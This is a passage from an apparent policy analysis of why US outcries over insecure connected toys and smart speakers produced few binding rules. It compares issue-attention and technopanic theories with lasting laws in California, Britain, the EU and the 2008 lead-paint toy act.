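The influence of lobbying is harder to judge. Industry money clearly mattered in the KidVid fight, and trade groups weakened the state bills on smart speakers. But no agency proposed a general federal rule on connected toys, so there was no open fight to examine. Companies may have discouraged a proposal in private, or officials may have expected a fight and avoided it.

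### A voluntary label

The federal government eventually created a general security program for connected devices, but it is voluntary. In March 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, set up the US Cyber Trust Mark, a label for wireless consumer products that meet security requirements. A shopper could scan a code on the label to learn how long the maker promises security support and how to set up the device safely.

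The Cyber Trust Mark program has had a difficult start. The FCC chose the testing company UL Solutions to lead the program, then paused it in June 2025 because of the company's ties to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). UL Solutions withdrew that December. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) named the ioXt Alliance as the replacement in April. DiMolfetta's *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year* (2026) reported that, in late October, a commissioner hoped labeled products would reach shoppers within a year.

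The FCC is asking for comments, due by December 23, 2026, on a plan to make companies renew their Cyber Trust Mark certification every three years. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reports that it may also require more frequent checks on baby monitors, home security cameras and products marketed to children. That would be a sensible response to Cayla and CloudPets, though it would come almost a decade late. A company can still avoid every requirement by not applying for the label, and a secure toy could earn it regardless of what the toy says to children.

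The label came too late to have taken the place of a rule in the 2010s, but it suggests that officials and companies still preferred a voluntary approach, as most commenters at the CPSC's 2018 hearing had.

### Leaving the decision to parents

COPPA relies mainly on a parent's permission, so it mostly leaves each household to judge whether a product that records a child is worth having. An agency that sees this as the household's decision has less reason to set a standard for the product itself.

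The *Post* made a similar argument against KidVid, saying that the plan would protect children from their parents' weaknesses and that this was not a proper role of government. Beales agreed, and thought the argument was even stronger by 2004, because parents could buy DVDs or record programs and skip the commercials. In his view, the FTC had done best against practices that parents could not prevent or control, such as false claims about what a toy could do.

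Westen replied that, by this reasoning, deceiving a child is acceptable as long as the child has a parent. He also asked why companies spent $15 billion a year advertising to children if parents made all the decisions.

Beales's principle is a fairly good argument for regulating connected toys. A parent can refuse to buy sugary cereal, but nobody looking at Cayla in a shop could tell that a stranger could connect to it without a passcode. A parent who buys an AI toy also cannot know in advance everything it will say. And when parents do refuse to buy a toy, it stays on sale, so they protect only their own children.

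The same idea appears in the FTC's test of unfairness, which covers only injuries that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. The agency set out this test in a 1980 letter to Congress, while KidVid was under way, and Congress later wrote it into law. Harm from a hidden security flaw should easily qualify. But a company that clearly warned parents about its toy's recordings or conversation could argue that they could have avoided the harm by not buying the toy.

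However, American law does not always leave children's protection to parents. Limits on choking hazards in toys do not depend on parental approval, and the 2008 toy-safety law made physical safety standards mandatory for every manufacturer. The ban on advertising premium telephone numbers to young children also applies regardless of parental consent. Reliance on parents therefore helps explain the form COPPA took, but not why officials treated a talking doll mainly as a privacy problem.

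### Which explanation fits best?

The difficulty of writing rules under the FTC's general power best predicts which problems got binding rules. Where Congress passed a specific law and allowed the ordinary procedure, as it did for children's data, telemarketing and contact lenses, the FTC wrote a binding rule, usually within a year of proposing it. No such law covered smart speakers that record adults or toys that say harmful things, and these got guidance and individual cases at most. Neither agency saw harmful talk as its job, which also helps explain why no rule covered it.

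A specific law gives the FTC a simpler procedure. It also protects the agency politically, because Congress is less likely to attack a rule it ordered. The record cannot show which effect mattered more, so it does not settle the dispute between Lubbers and Walters.

Magnuson-Moss also binds only the FTC, so it cannot explain the CPSC's narrow view of its own mandate or why Congress never passed a law on connected devices. For years, senators wrote to toy makers and the FTC about listening toys, and Congress could have given the FTC the same rulemaking shortcut for dolls with microphones that it had given the agency for contact lenses.

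## Does public attention fade before rules can be written?

Congress may have failed to act on listening devices because the public lost interest before a bill could pass. A news story can be over in a week, while a bill usually takes months or years. The best-known account of this problem is the economist Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), which describes an "issue-attention cycle" in which a public problem leaps into prominence, stays there briefly and then fades, although it remains largely unsolved.

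Downs thought that public alarm did not follow the real state of a problem. The cycle begins with a pre-problem stage, when conditions are usually worse than they will be later but only some experts and interest groups are worried. Then a dramatic event alarms everyone else, and people feel confident that the problem can be fixed quickly. In the third stage they realize how much a solution would cost, often because the problem comes from something that benefits millions of people, as smog comes from cars. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and stop thinking about the problem, and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually competing for their attention. Finally the problem enters "a twilight realm of lesser attention", where interest occasionally revives.

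Downs thought this last stage differed from the first because the government may have created agencies and programs during the surge of interest, and these almost always outlive it. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which dated from the early War on Poverty and still existed after poverty had faded as a central issue. An old problem can also regain attention by becoming part of a newer one. Problems that have been through the cycle therefore almost always get more attention and effort, on average, than problems the public has not yet discovered.

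COPPA fits this part of the model well. Few people now remember the websites that questioned children in the 1990s, but the FTC still enforces the law they prompted. Talking toys returned to the news in 2025 as part of a wider concern about chatbots.

### Do listening devices fit the model?

Not every problem goes through the cycle. According to Downs, the problems that go through it usually harm a minority, often less than 15 percent of the population. They come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They are also not intrinsically exciting, or no longer are.

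Connected toys clearly harmed a minority of people. The VTech breach exposed about three million American children's accounts, equal to roughly 1 percent of the country's population. Smart speakers fit this pattern less clearly, because a third of Americans aged 12 and over owned one by 2021, and any of them could have set off an accidental recording. Most owners, though, probably never learned of any harm to themselves.

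The condition about benefits suits speakers better than toys. Millions of owners liked their speakers, and Amazon valued the recordings. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill, he cited the kind of costs that Downs expected people to notice in the third stage. A pairing button on Cayla, by contrast, would have required little sacrifice from anyone, and Downs accepted that technology can sometimes remove a problem cheaply. Public dismay at the cost of a solution is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of a toy security rule.

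Public excitement about insecure toys probably did wear off. A doll that might spy on a child makes a good story, but by the time of CloudPets the press had already covered several insecure toys. Downs noted that interest in the causes of the 1960s riots fell sharply once television stopped showing riots every night, and with an unprotected database, television has very little to show even at first.

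### What governments keep when attention falls

Downs relied on his own impression of events. Peters and Hogwood (*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, 1985) instead counted changes in the organization of the US federal government. They used the government's official manual to find every body that officials created, abolished or replaced between March 4, 1933, and July 1, 1982, then sorted the 2,071 changes by policy area and decade.

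Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak in organizational change. To compare these peaks with public concern, Peters and Hogwood used 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. The answers covered twelve of their policy areas. Organizational change peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of these areas and in the following decade in four. Welfare was the only area where it peaked before public concern. The creation of new organizations followed public concern less closely, peaking before it in three areas. Still, the government usually responded during the decade of greatest concern or soon afterward.

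Peters and Hogwood then tested Downs's claim about what remains after attention fades. They reported that activity in defense, international affairs, welfare, education and transportation was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. They could not make this comparison for areas that peaked in the 1930s or 1970s, the first and last decades in the data.

The 66 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. Peters and Hogwood do not explain how they averaged it. Their table puts the peak for education in the 1970s, which leaves no later period to compare, and their list omits housing, which peaked in the 1940s. The periods also differ in length. Their "1930s" covers less than seven years, and their "1970s" runs to mid-1982. Dividing their counts by the length of each period gives a more mixed result.

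| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before the peak decade | Changes per year after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Activity was higher after the peak in three areas and lower in two, and it did not stop in any of the five. The counts therefore support Downs's view that attention has a lasting effect, but they give weaker support to the idea that it nearly always leaves more activity than before.

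Much of the later activity replaced existing organizations. In commerce, replacements made up 38 percent of all changes in the 1930s, when the New Deal created many new bodies, and 76 percent in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood suggest that governments that do a great deal in a short time make mistakes they later have to correct. COPPA has a similar history on a small scale, since the FTC has amended its rule twice without Congress having to pass the law again.

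A count of organizations cannot show whether anyone wrote a binding standard. COPPA would not have appeared in this data, because Congress gave the work to an existing agency. Officials can also reorganize a department without changing its policies. Decades are too long a unit to capture the toy scandals, which ran from Hello Barbie in 2015 to the withdrawal of CloudPets in 2018. And since every item in the data is a government action, the data cannot include cases where the public got angry and the government did nothing.

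Few Americans probably ever named talking dolls as the country's most important problem. Peters and Hogwood measured peaks of concern about war, jobs and energy, so their findings may not apply to a much smaller outcry.

They also noticed that Downs did not make clear whether the public realizes the cost of a solution before or after the government acts. This timing helps explain the difference between COPPA and the later cases. If the public realizes the cost afterward, programs and agencies already exist and will not disappear when people lose interest. COPPA was already in place when interest in children's websites fell, whereas the American outcry over connected toys faded before there was a new program.

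### Why policy changes in jumps

Peters and Hogwood's counts show that activity comes in bursts but do not explain why. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones offer an explanation they call punctuated equilibrium. Most policies stay nearly the same for long periods, and a few change dramatically.

Stability comes from negative feedback, in which pressure from one side produces opposing pressure from the other. Trade groups put this kind of opposing pressure on the Illinois bill on device microphones.

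Dramatic policy change comes from positive feedback, in which one step makes the next more likely. Political leaders notice that people are worried about an issue and talk about it more, which makes people more worried. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* describes how, if this goes far enough, a policy can move from one steady level to a much higher or lower one. Baumgartner and Jones give the creation of Medicare in 1965 as an example of a change that was more than a small adjustment to earlier policy.

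Peters and Hogwood's figures for the environment show such a jump. They recorded no changes to federal environmental organizations before the 1960s, 11 during that decade, and 22 from 1970 to mid-1982. Other areas were steadier, such as agriculture, which had between 21 and 55 changes in every period.

If policy works this way, three outcries that led to no federal standard do not show that a fourth will fail. Each may have fallen short of the level at which pressure starts to build on itself. But nobody knows that level in advance, so punctuated equilibrium is better for describing past changes than for predicting the next one.

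Baumgartner and Jones also stress that campaigners who fail in one place can try another. States reformed welfare first, and the national tobacco settlement grew out of legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others copied. Similarly, California passed a security law for connected devices in 2018, after Congress had spent years mostly sending letters.

Political scientists, notably Thomas Birkland, use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that moves a problem up the political agenda. The energy crises of the 1970s had this effect on a large scale. Peters and Hogwood counted three changes to federal energy organizations in the 1960s and 40 from 1970 to mid-1982, more than half of all the energy-related changes in their data.

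They think crises follow a different course from the problems Downs had in mind. Boredom could not end public attention to World War II, and drivers notice a fuel shortage for as long as it lasts. The breaches at VTech and CloudPets were sudden and widely reported, but parents could not easily tell whether anyone had used their child's data. The Portland couple's Echo sent out a recording of them, but they had only been talking about hardwood floors. These events got attention but did not give many people a continuing reason to demand a law.

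### Cycles of fear about technology

The general models treat a talking doll like any other public problem. Other writers think new technologies have their own cycle, particularly when children use them.

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) describes how concern about radio practically disappeared, while researchers went on to ask nearly identical questions about comic books, television, video games and social media. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared the way many of them listened to a chronic alcoholic's drinking.

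Orben divides the cycle into four stages. It begins when a technology spreads and people connect it to a social change that already worries them. Many also believe that technology shapes society and is largely beyond society's control. In one study she cites, 53 percent of policymakers agreed that technology was an autonomous force that nobody could stop. Politicians then gain by standing up for children, but they hand the search for a solution to scientists. The scientists have no shared theory to carry over from the last technology, so they start again. Before they can give useful advice, a newer technology arrives, and the public and politicians turn to that.

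Research arrives late partly because scientists start with questions that are too broad, such as whether smartphones cause depression. They take years to work out that the answer depends on the child, the content and how the child uses the device, and most of what they learn does not carry over to the next technology. Meanwhile, the current technology becomes harder to change. Orben takes this point from David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's harms are apparent, so much else depends on it that controlling it is slow and expensive.

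Fading attention explains some of the complaints about listening toys better than others. It takes a long study to find out whether a child who confides in a doll becomes lonelier or plays less imaginatively. But testers needed only a phone to demonstrate the security flaw in the Cayla doll while it was still on sale. American officials had good evidence about security in time and still wrote no general standard for it.

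Laws also sometimes pass without much evidence. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and according to Orben his book was instrumental in getting laws passed to restrict them, but adolescent aggression remained a problem.

Orben has since put more of the blame on companies. According to the University of Cambridge, she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argue in the journal *Science* that technology companies leave safety research to independent scientists, who lack data and money. They say the companies then use the lack of firm evidence to resist regulation, which gives them less reason to pay for research. They propose public registries of harm and a system of "minimum viable evidence", in which officials would start testing remedies before scientists had proved what caused a harm. Officials would require even less evidence if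 a company obstructed research.

Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, defines a "technopanic" as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology, especially when young people use it. He thinks that advocates, researchers, journalists and politicians all benefit from exaggerating threats and reinforce one another's claims. He fears that society will restrict useful technologies before anybody has shown harm, whereas Orben worries that it responds too slowly to technologies that may be harmful.

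Thierer suggests several reasons why panics pass. New technologies may appear so quickly that the conditions for any one panic soon disappear, or a new fear may crowd out an old one. Journalists and political elites may lose interest, and people may adapt. He presents these as ideas for future study and gives no measurements for choosing between them. He also suspects that panics now peak and fade faster but are less severe. If he is right, and if policy changes only when pressure passes some threshold, a series of small panics may be less likely to produce a law than one large one.

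The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gives a similar account. ITIF's *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), by Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn, argues that privacy advocates make outsized claims, which the press spreads to the public and policymakers. People then come to appreciate the product, and everyone moves on. Castro's *The Sky is Not Falling* (2015) names the four phases "Trusting Beginnings", "Rising Panic", "Deflating Fears" and "Moving On". ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015) finds the pattern in reactions to products from the Kodak camera of 1888 to commercial drones.

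### Did the fears fade because they were wrong?

If privacy warnings "routinely fail to materialize", as Castro and McQuinn claim, then legislators were right to wait, and the lack of durable rules needs little further explanation. They add that unfounded fear also does harm. Seven in ten consumers said privacy concerns would keep them from using Google Glass, a computer worn like glasses, and opposition from privacy advocates helped to delay smart electricity meters.

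Some warnings do look poor in retrospect, such as the National Security Agency's alarm over Furby. When Google announced Gmail in 2004, critics objected that the company would read people's email, and they tried to stop it from matching advertisements to the text. Thierer replies that software did the reading, that nobody had to use the service, and that about 425 million people were using it by mid-2012. Radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, which identify objects wirelessly, drew worldwide boycotts in the mid-2000s, and some evangelical Christians feared that they were a sign of the Antichrist. Frith notes in *Radio-Frequency Identification* that the tags are now in subway cards and highway toll systems.

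Critics of a new device can also overlook the privacy it provides. Wittes and Liu (2016) point out in *Privacy paradox* that people worry about companies tracking their internet searches but forget that searching lets them find sensitive material without facing another person. A smart speaker offers some of the same privacy to someone who is alone in the room and has an embarrassing question.

A technology's popularity is weak evidence that fears about it were mistaken. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. People may therefore stop worrying about a product because they are used to it, whether or not it is safe.

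A warning can also seem false because somebody acted on it. If no one ever stole a recording through Hello Barbie's encryption flaw, ToyTalk's patch may be the reason. Slaw's *Privacy Panic Cycle*, a reply to Castro and McQuinn, argues that new products may have real privacy problems even when the public overreacts. It says designers should compare the risks with those of existing technology and build in protection from the start.

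News coverage also faded for faults that were plainly real, including Cayla's open Bluetooth link, CloudPets' unprotected database and the tracking code in children's apps. No one had shown these warnings to be wrong. The sceptics' explanation may well hold for Furby and perhaps for Gmail, but not for the toys with the worst security.

### How long did the attention last?

Castro also charted the number of articles on RFID and privacy for each two-year period from 2000 to 2015. A similar count for dolls and speakers would show when press interest peaked and how fast it fell. The dates of letters, complaints and bills are a rougher guide and mainly reflect the interest of politicians and campaigners.

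By that measure, attention lasted a long time. Thierer reports that Markey and Barton, who later questioned VTech and Mattel, attacked data collection by Amazon's Kindle Fire tablet in October 2011. Letters, complaints and bills about toys and speakers continued at least until August 2022, when California's bill passed both chambers.

Nearly seven years passed between the VTech breach and that vote, longer than Congress took to pass COPPA and longer than the FTC took on average to finish a rule under its slow general procedure. That was enough time to write a standard, but no single group pressed for one throughout. Interest moved from toys to speakers and from Washington to the states, and most people who signed petitions against a doll probably never heard of the later bills.

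Public concern can also outlast press coverage. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of polls on the environment, the problem Downs had used as his example. Few people still named pollution when pollsters asked about the country's biggest problems, but support for protecting the environment had lasted.

Smart devices seem to have had some of this quieter support. In 2014, a year before Hello Barbie went on sale, 87 percent of consumers in a survey quoted by the FTC's staff were concerned about the type of data that such devices collected. Castro cited the figure to argue that poll numbers should not drive policy, and saying yes to a pollster does take little effort. Still, the survey suggests that the scandals drew on a worry many people already had.

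### Is attention necessary, and is it enough?

Public attention is not enough to produce a law. In 2006, during a panic over sexual predators online, a bill to ban access to social networking sites in schools and libraries won 410 votes in the House of Representatives. Thierer notes that it died in the Senate. Neither the petitions against Hello Barbie nor the coverage of CloudPets led to a vote in Congress.

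Public attention probably matters most for a first rule, when companies that would have to change have a strong reason to object and legislators can easily do nothing. The campaign against children's websites gave Congress a reason to pass COPPA in 1998. Once a rule exists, officials can extend it with much less public pressure. The FTC extended the COPPA rule to recordings of children's voices in 2013, before the outcry over talking dolls had begun. This is consistent with Peters and Hogwood's finding that governments go on replacing and adjusting what they created during a surge of public attention.

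California's 2022 vote shows that a new bill can also pass after a scandal has left the headlines. Fading attention may have mattered more once the bill reached the governor, who faced little public pressure to sign it.

Public attention also has to come when there is a law or proposal that somebody can use. The FTC had a request ready for Congress in 1998, and the German regulator had a surveillance law it could apply to the Cayla doll. Most American campaigners wanted the doll removed from stores, which required no new law.

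## Which consumer backlashes did produce lasting rules?

Some politicians asked for new laws, and several outside Washington succeeded. California passed laws on televisions with voice recognition in 2015 and on the security of connected devices in 2018. Britain and the European Union have since adopted broader security rules. Congress rewrote toy safety law in 2008, after companies recalled millions of toys, many of them coated in lead paint.

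These cases matter because we can't learn why backlashes fail by studying only failures. If press coverage faded quickly in every failed case, fading coverage would look like the cause, even if it had faded just as quickly in the successful ones. Social scientists call this selection bias. The political scientist Barbara Geddes gave an example in 1990. Scholars who studied a few fast-growing economies, such as South Korea and Taiwan, had concluded that suppressing labor unions helped growth. Geddes examined a much larger set of developing countries and found that the connection mostly disappeared.

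### Televisions that listened

In late 2014 Samsung introduced a voice-controlled television. The following February, journalists noticed that its privacy policy warned customers that anything personal they said could be among the data "captured and transmitted to a third party". Privacy campaigners compared the set to the telescreens in George Orwell's *1984*. Samsung replied that it neither kept nor sold the audio, that customers turned the feature on with the remote control, and that an icon showed when the feature was active.

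California's governor signed a law on connected televisions on October 6, 2015, eight months after the Samsung story broke, and it took effect on January 1, 2016, according to the National Law Review (2015). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Connected Televisions* (2015) attributes the bill to the Samsung outcry. The campaign against Hello Barbie was under way that spring, but the analysis does not cite toys as a reason for the bill.

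The bill passed the Assembly 74–0 and the Senate 40–0, and the committee knew of no opposition. It had become easy to accept by then because, according to the California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2015), the Senate had removed requirements for user consent before voice recognition was first enabled, an on/off control, and a signal that the feature was active. Under the two main duties that remained, a company must prominently tell the user during setup that the television can record speech, and it may not use or sell recordings for advertising if it collected them to improve voice recognition.

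Justia's *2025 California Code* (2025) still includes the law, so it has easily passed the five-year mark. However, no prosecutor appears to have announced a case under it. Only public prosecutors can seek the penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and the Senate committee warned in 2015 that they might not pursue violators because of limited resources or other priorities. The law may have lasted partly because it costs manufacturers so little.

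### The Teddy Bear and Toaster Act

Talking dolls had a more direct influence on California's 2018 law, SB 327. Its author, state senator Hannah-Beth Jackson, held up a My Friend Cayla doll at a hearing on May 9, 2017. She asked whether parents would buy it if they knew it could record their children and hackers could manipulate it, according to GovTech's *Tech Industry, Lawmakers at Odds Over Rules for Internet-Connected Devices*. BuzzFeed's *Toys that spy on children could be banned in California* presented the bill as a response to complaints about Cayla and i-Que. Despite the headline, the bill regulated devices and would not have banned any toy outright.

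Reed Smith's *California legislature seeks to regulate IoT data security* (2018) quotes a Senate analysis that warned of strangers using devices to "conduct surreptitious surveillance on homes or to communicate through devices directly", both of which Bouvet's testers had done with the Cayla doll.

The early version would also have required devices to signal visibly or audibly whenever they collected data. Business groups objected that federal laws such as COPPA already covered these products. A lobbyist for the California Chamber of Commerce cited the FTC's $2.2 million settlement with the television maker Vizio, which had collected viewing data without consent. The Toy Association added that state attorneys general could already go after bad actors. The Security Industry Association (2017), which represented about 800 companies, complained that the bill, nicknamed the Teddy Bear and Toaster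 Act, would place "heavy burdens" on manufacturers.

Two Democrats on the committee abstained until Jackson promised to work with the industry. The bill was then on the legislature's inactive list from June 2017 to January 2018, according to LegiScan's *CA SB327* (2018). The legislature passed a much narrower version in August 2018, by 53 votes to 22 in the Assembly and 28 to 9 in the Senate. Ad Law Access' *California passes bill requiring reasonable security features for connected devices* (2018) called it "lighter" because the legislature had dropped the duties on disclosure and consent.

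The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018) has required manufacturers since January 1, 2020, to give every connected device sold in the state "reasonable" security features that suit the device and the information it handles. If people can log in to a device from outside the local network, its security counts as reasonable when each unit has its own password or the user must create a new one before first use.

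The password test points to another cause. *Calif. starts ball rolling with novel internet of things law* (2018) attributes the bill to attacks on routers and baby monitors with easily guessed passwords, especially one in October 2016, when criminals used a program called Mirai to take over cameras and other devices by trying factory passwords such as "admin". They then used the devices to flood Dyn, an internet company, with traffic, which temporarily cut people off from Netflix and Twitter.

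Mirai probably shaped the text of the law more than the toys did, since Cayla had no password to change. The law's general duty to provide reasonable security should cover the doll, because the law includes devices that have a Bluetooth address and connect to the internet indirectly. But that duty protects a device and the information "contained therein", so it probably would not have covered the CloudPets breach, which exposed a database on a server.

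SB 327 has been a binding standard for almost seven years, but there is little evidence that anyone enforces it. Individuals cannot sue under it, and no public prosecutor seems to have announced a case.

### Britain turned a voluntary code into law

In March 2018 the British government published a draft code with thirteen security steps for makers of connected products. The accompanying report, *Secure by Design*, noted that some children's products had left voice recordings open to the public, and cited a BBC story from 2017, the year of the CloudPets breach. The minister's foreword mentioned the Mirai and WannaCry cyberattacks but not toys. The toy scandals were therefore part of the official case for action, but probably not the main part.

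Mirai was also evidence against the argument that families should decide for themselves what to buy. An insecure camera can help attack a company on the other side of the world, and most of the harm falls on people other than the camera's owner or maker. The government added that shoppers could not easily tell good security from bad. It still preferred to leave the problem to the market, but said it would make the guidelines compulsory if the market did not solve it quickly.

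Britain's detailed regulations took effect on April 29, 2024, more than six years after the draft code. According to a timeline from DSIT, Britain's science and technology department, ministers announced in January 2020 that they intended to legislate. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act became law in December 2022, and Parliament approved the regulations in September 2023.

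Three of the thirteen steps became legal duties. Manufacturers may not use universal or easily guessable default passwords, and they must give people a way to report security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The rules cover smart speakers and televisions, and the UK Government stressed in its *Government response to the call for views* that they would follow international standards manufacturers already knew. The regulations, *2023 No. 1007* (2023), refer to a 2020 European technical standard that was developed from the British code. The American guide that federal safety staff were helping to draft in 2019 never became law.

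DSIT described the regime as the first in the world to set minimum security requirements before such products go on sale. It seems to have overlooked California, which had required reasonable security since 2020, though the British duties are more specific than California's.

*New product security regime for smart devices* puts the maximum fine at £10 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), which enforces the law, promised in its *Regulations* to be "pragmatic and proportionate" and to take account of how new the law is.

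The formal enforcement actions OPSS published from October 2025 to March 2026 include none under the connected-product law, though it may have settled some cases informally. In the same months it ordered two toys withdrawn from online sale because small parts could choke a child, so it evidently had the time and powers to act against unsafe toys.

Choking hazards are easier to check than cybersecurity. The UK Government's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* looked at 70 companies and could not determine whether 34 of them had published the required information about updates. Some manufacturers also did not know whether the law covered products that reach the internet only through a Bluetooth link to another device, as the Cayla doll did. Even if the law covers such a doll, a ban on bad passwords does not obviously help when a product has no password.

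The law has survived a change of government. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 and proposed an amendment in November 2025 that lets manufacturers rely on security labels from Singapore and Japan. The Conservative opposition welcomed the amendment because it would remove barriers to trade (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Both parties therefore accept the law, though there is still no visible record of its enforcement.

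### The European Union and the Norwegian toy tests

The clearest official link between the toy scandals and a binding standard is in the European Union. In the memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive 2014/53/EU* (2021), the European Commission cites the Norwegian Consumer Council's December 2016 tests and European consumer groups' subsequent calls for action. It acknowledges that the EU's toy safety law included no requirements on privacy or personal data. It also says that toys are "just a part of a broader sector" with similar risks, and lists cameras, alarms and fitness trackers.

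The Commission could act without a new statute because a 2014 law on radio equipment already allowed it to apply extra requirements to classes of product it chose. It used this power to require that devices protect networks, personal data and privacy, and guard against fraud. It also aimed to avoid differing national rules, which would be hardest on small companies. The Chiara (2022) report, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30 Supplementing Directive 2014/53/EU on Radio Equipment*, dates the start of the public consultation to 2019.

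The EU rules fit the Cayla doll better than the British law does. A toy with a radio link that can process personal data must protect that data whether or not the toy connects to the internet, according to the UK Government's *Regulation (EU) 2022/30 factsheet*.

Cooley's *New EU rules on cybersecurity adopted under the Radio Equipment Directive* (2022) reported that the rules were due to apply from August 1, 2024. The Commission postponed them by a year because the bodies writing the technical standards needed more time. They have applied since August 1, 2025, more than eight years after the Norwegian tests, and it is too early to judge their enforcement.

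The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) ends these rules on December 11, 2027, the day the EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect. The Act keeps all the same security requirements and extends them to nearly all products with software or a data connection. Manufacturers must also supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Since September 2026 they have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Talking toys and home voice assistants face stricter checks before sale. The EU is replacing a narrow rule with a broader one, a common pattern in Peters and Hogwood's data on government organizations.

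Security rules don't stop a secure toy from saying harmful things. The EU's new toy regulation, which entered into force in January 2026 and applies from August 2030, begins to address this by requiring manufacturers to assess a toy's risks to children's mental health and cognitive development, as well as their physical health, before selling it. The assessment must include risks from digital features. Nobody yet knows how regulators will test for mental or cognitive harm.

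### Lead paint and the 2008 Act

The 2007 toy recalls produced a much faster response. In June, the company RC2 recalled about 1.5 million Thomas & Friends wooden trains and accessories because their paint contained lead, which can damage a child's brain. In early August Mattel's Fisher-Price division recalled nearly a million toys, including Elmo and Dora the Explorer figures, for the same reason. Less than two weeks later Mattel recalled a quarter of a million toy cars over lead paint, along with millions of toys containing small magnets that could tear a child's intestines if swallowed. Most of the toys came from factories in China.

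Children had already died from similar hazards. A toddler died in 2005 after swallowing magnets from a building set, and a four-year-old in Minneapolis died in 2006 after swallowing a lead charm from a bracelet that came free with a pair of shoes. Parents could not see anything wrong with the painted trains, just as they could not with a doll with weak security. But a laboratory could cheaply measure the lead in a paint chip, and everyone could compare the result with a legal limit.

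The CPSC had limited lead in toy paint to 600 parts per million since 1978, so the recalled products were already illegal when they arrived in the United States, but nothing ensured that they were checked before sale. The CPSC's staff had fallen from nearly 1,000 in 1980 to about 400 in 2007, and the agency could inspect only a small fraction of imports. The general safety standard for toys was mostly voluntary.

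In September 2007 the toy industry's trade association called for a federal requirement to test toys, hoping to restore parents' confidence before Christmas. Companies also had reason to fear different rules in each state. California restricted phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, in October 2007, and Washington State passed its own limits on lead and other chemicals the next spring. The CPSC would enforce the federal law, but its acting chairman, Nancy Nord, opposed parts of the Senate's bill, so the pressure for a stronger law came from elsewhere.

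Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act by 424 votes to 1 in the House and 89 to 3 in the Senate. President George W. Bush signed it on August 14, 2008, fourteen months after the Thomas recall.

The Act lowered the limit for lead in paint to 90 parts per million. It also limited lead in the materials of products for children aged 12 or under, first to 600 parts per million and then in stages to 100. It restricted six phthalates in toys and made the voluntary toy standard, ASTM F963, mandatory. That standard covers hazards such as sharp edges, small parts and magnets.

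The most important change was probably independent testing. A manufacturer or importer must send samples of a children's product to a CPSC-accepted laboratory, then certify based on the results that the product meets the rules. The product must also carry a label that lets the company trace where and when it was made. The Act raised the maximum penalty for a related series of violations from about $1.8 million to $15 million, increased the CPSC's authorized budget and set up a public database of complaints.

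### How Congress softened the Act

Large companies could spread the cost of a test over a million toys, while someone who carved wooden blocks at home might have only fifty sales to cover it. The lead limits also applied to goods already on store shelves. Thrift shops worried about secondhand clothes with metal zippers, and libraries worried about the ink in old picture books. Makers of children's bicycles and small motorcycles could not easily remove lead from some metal parts, though few children were likely to put those parts in their mouths.

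In January 2009, days before the first limits took effect, the CPSC postponed many of the testing requirements for a year, and later extended the delay. It did not postpone testing for the best-known dangers, such as lead paint and small parts.

Congress amended the Act in August 2011, with two votes against in the House and none recorded in the Senate. The amendments applied the strictest lead limit only to newly made products and exempted most secondhand goods and children's off-road vehicles. Ordinary books no longer needed independent tests. Businesses with annual sales of $1 million or less could skip some tests for products they made in small numbers, but they still had to test for lead paint and small parts.

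The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 clearly meets the test of durability, because its main requirements have remained in force through four changes of party in the White House. Toys still have to meet the compulsory standard and pass independent tests, and the lead limits of 90 and 100 parts per million still apply. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has since widened the list of restricted phthalates, and it was still announcing recalls for excess lead in 2025. By the agency's own count, toy recalls fell from 172 in fiscal 2008 to 34 in fiscal 2011, though some of that fall would have happened anyway because 2008 was an exceptional year.

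### Cars in 1966

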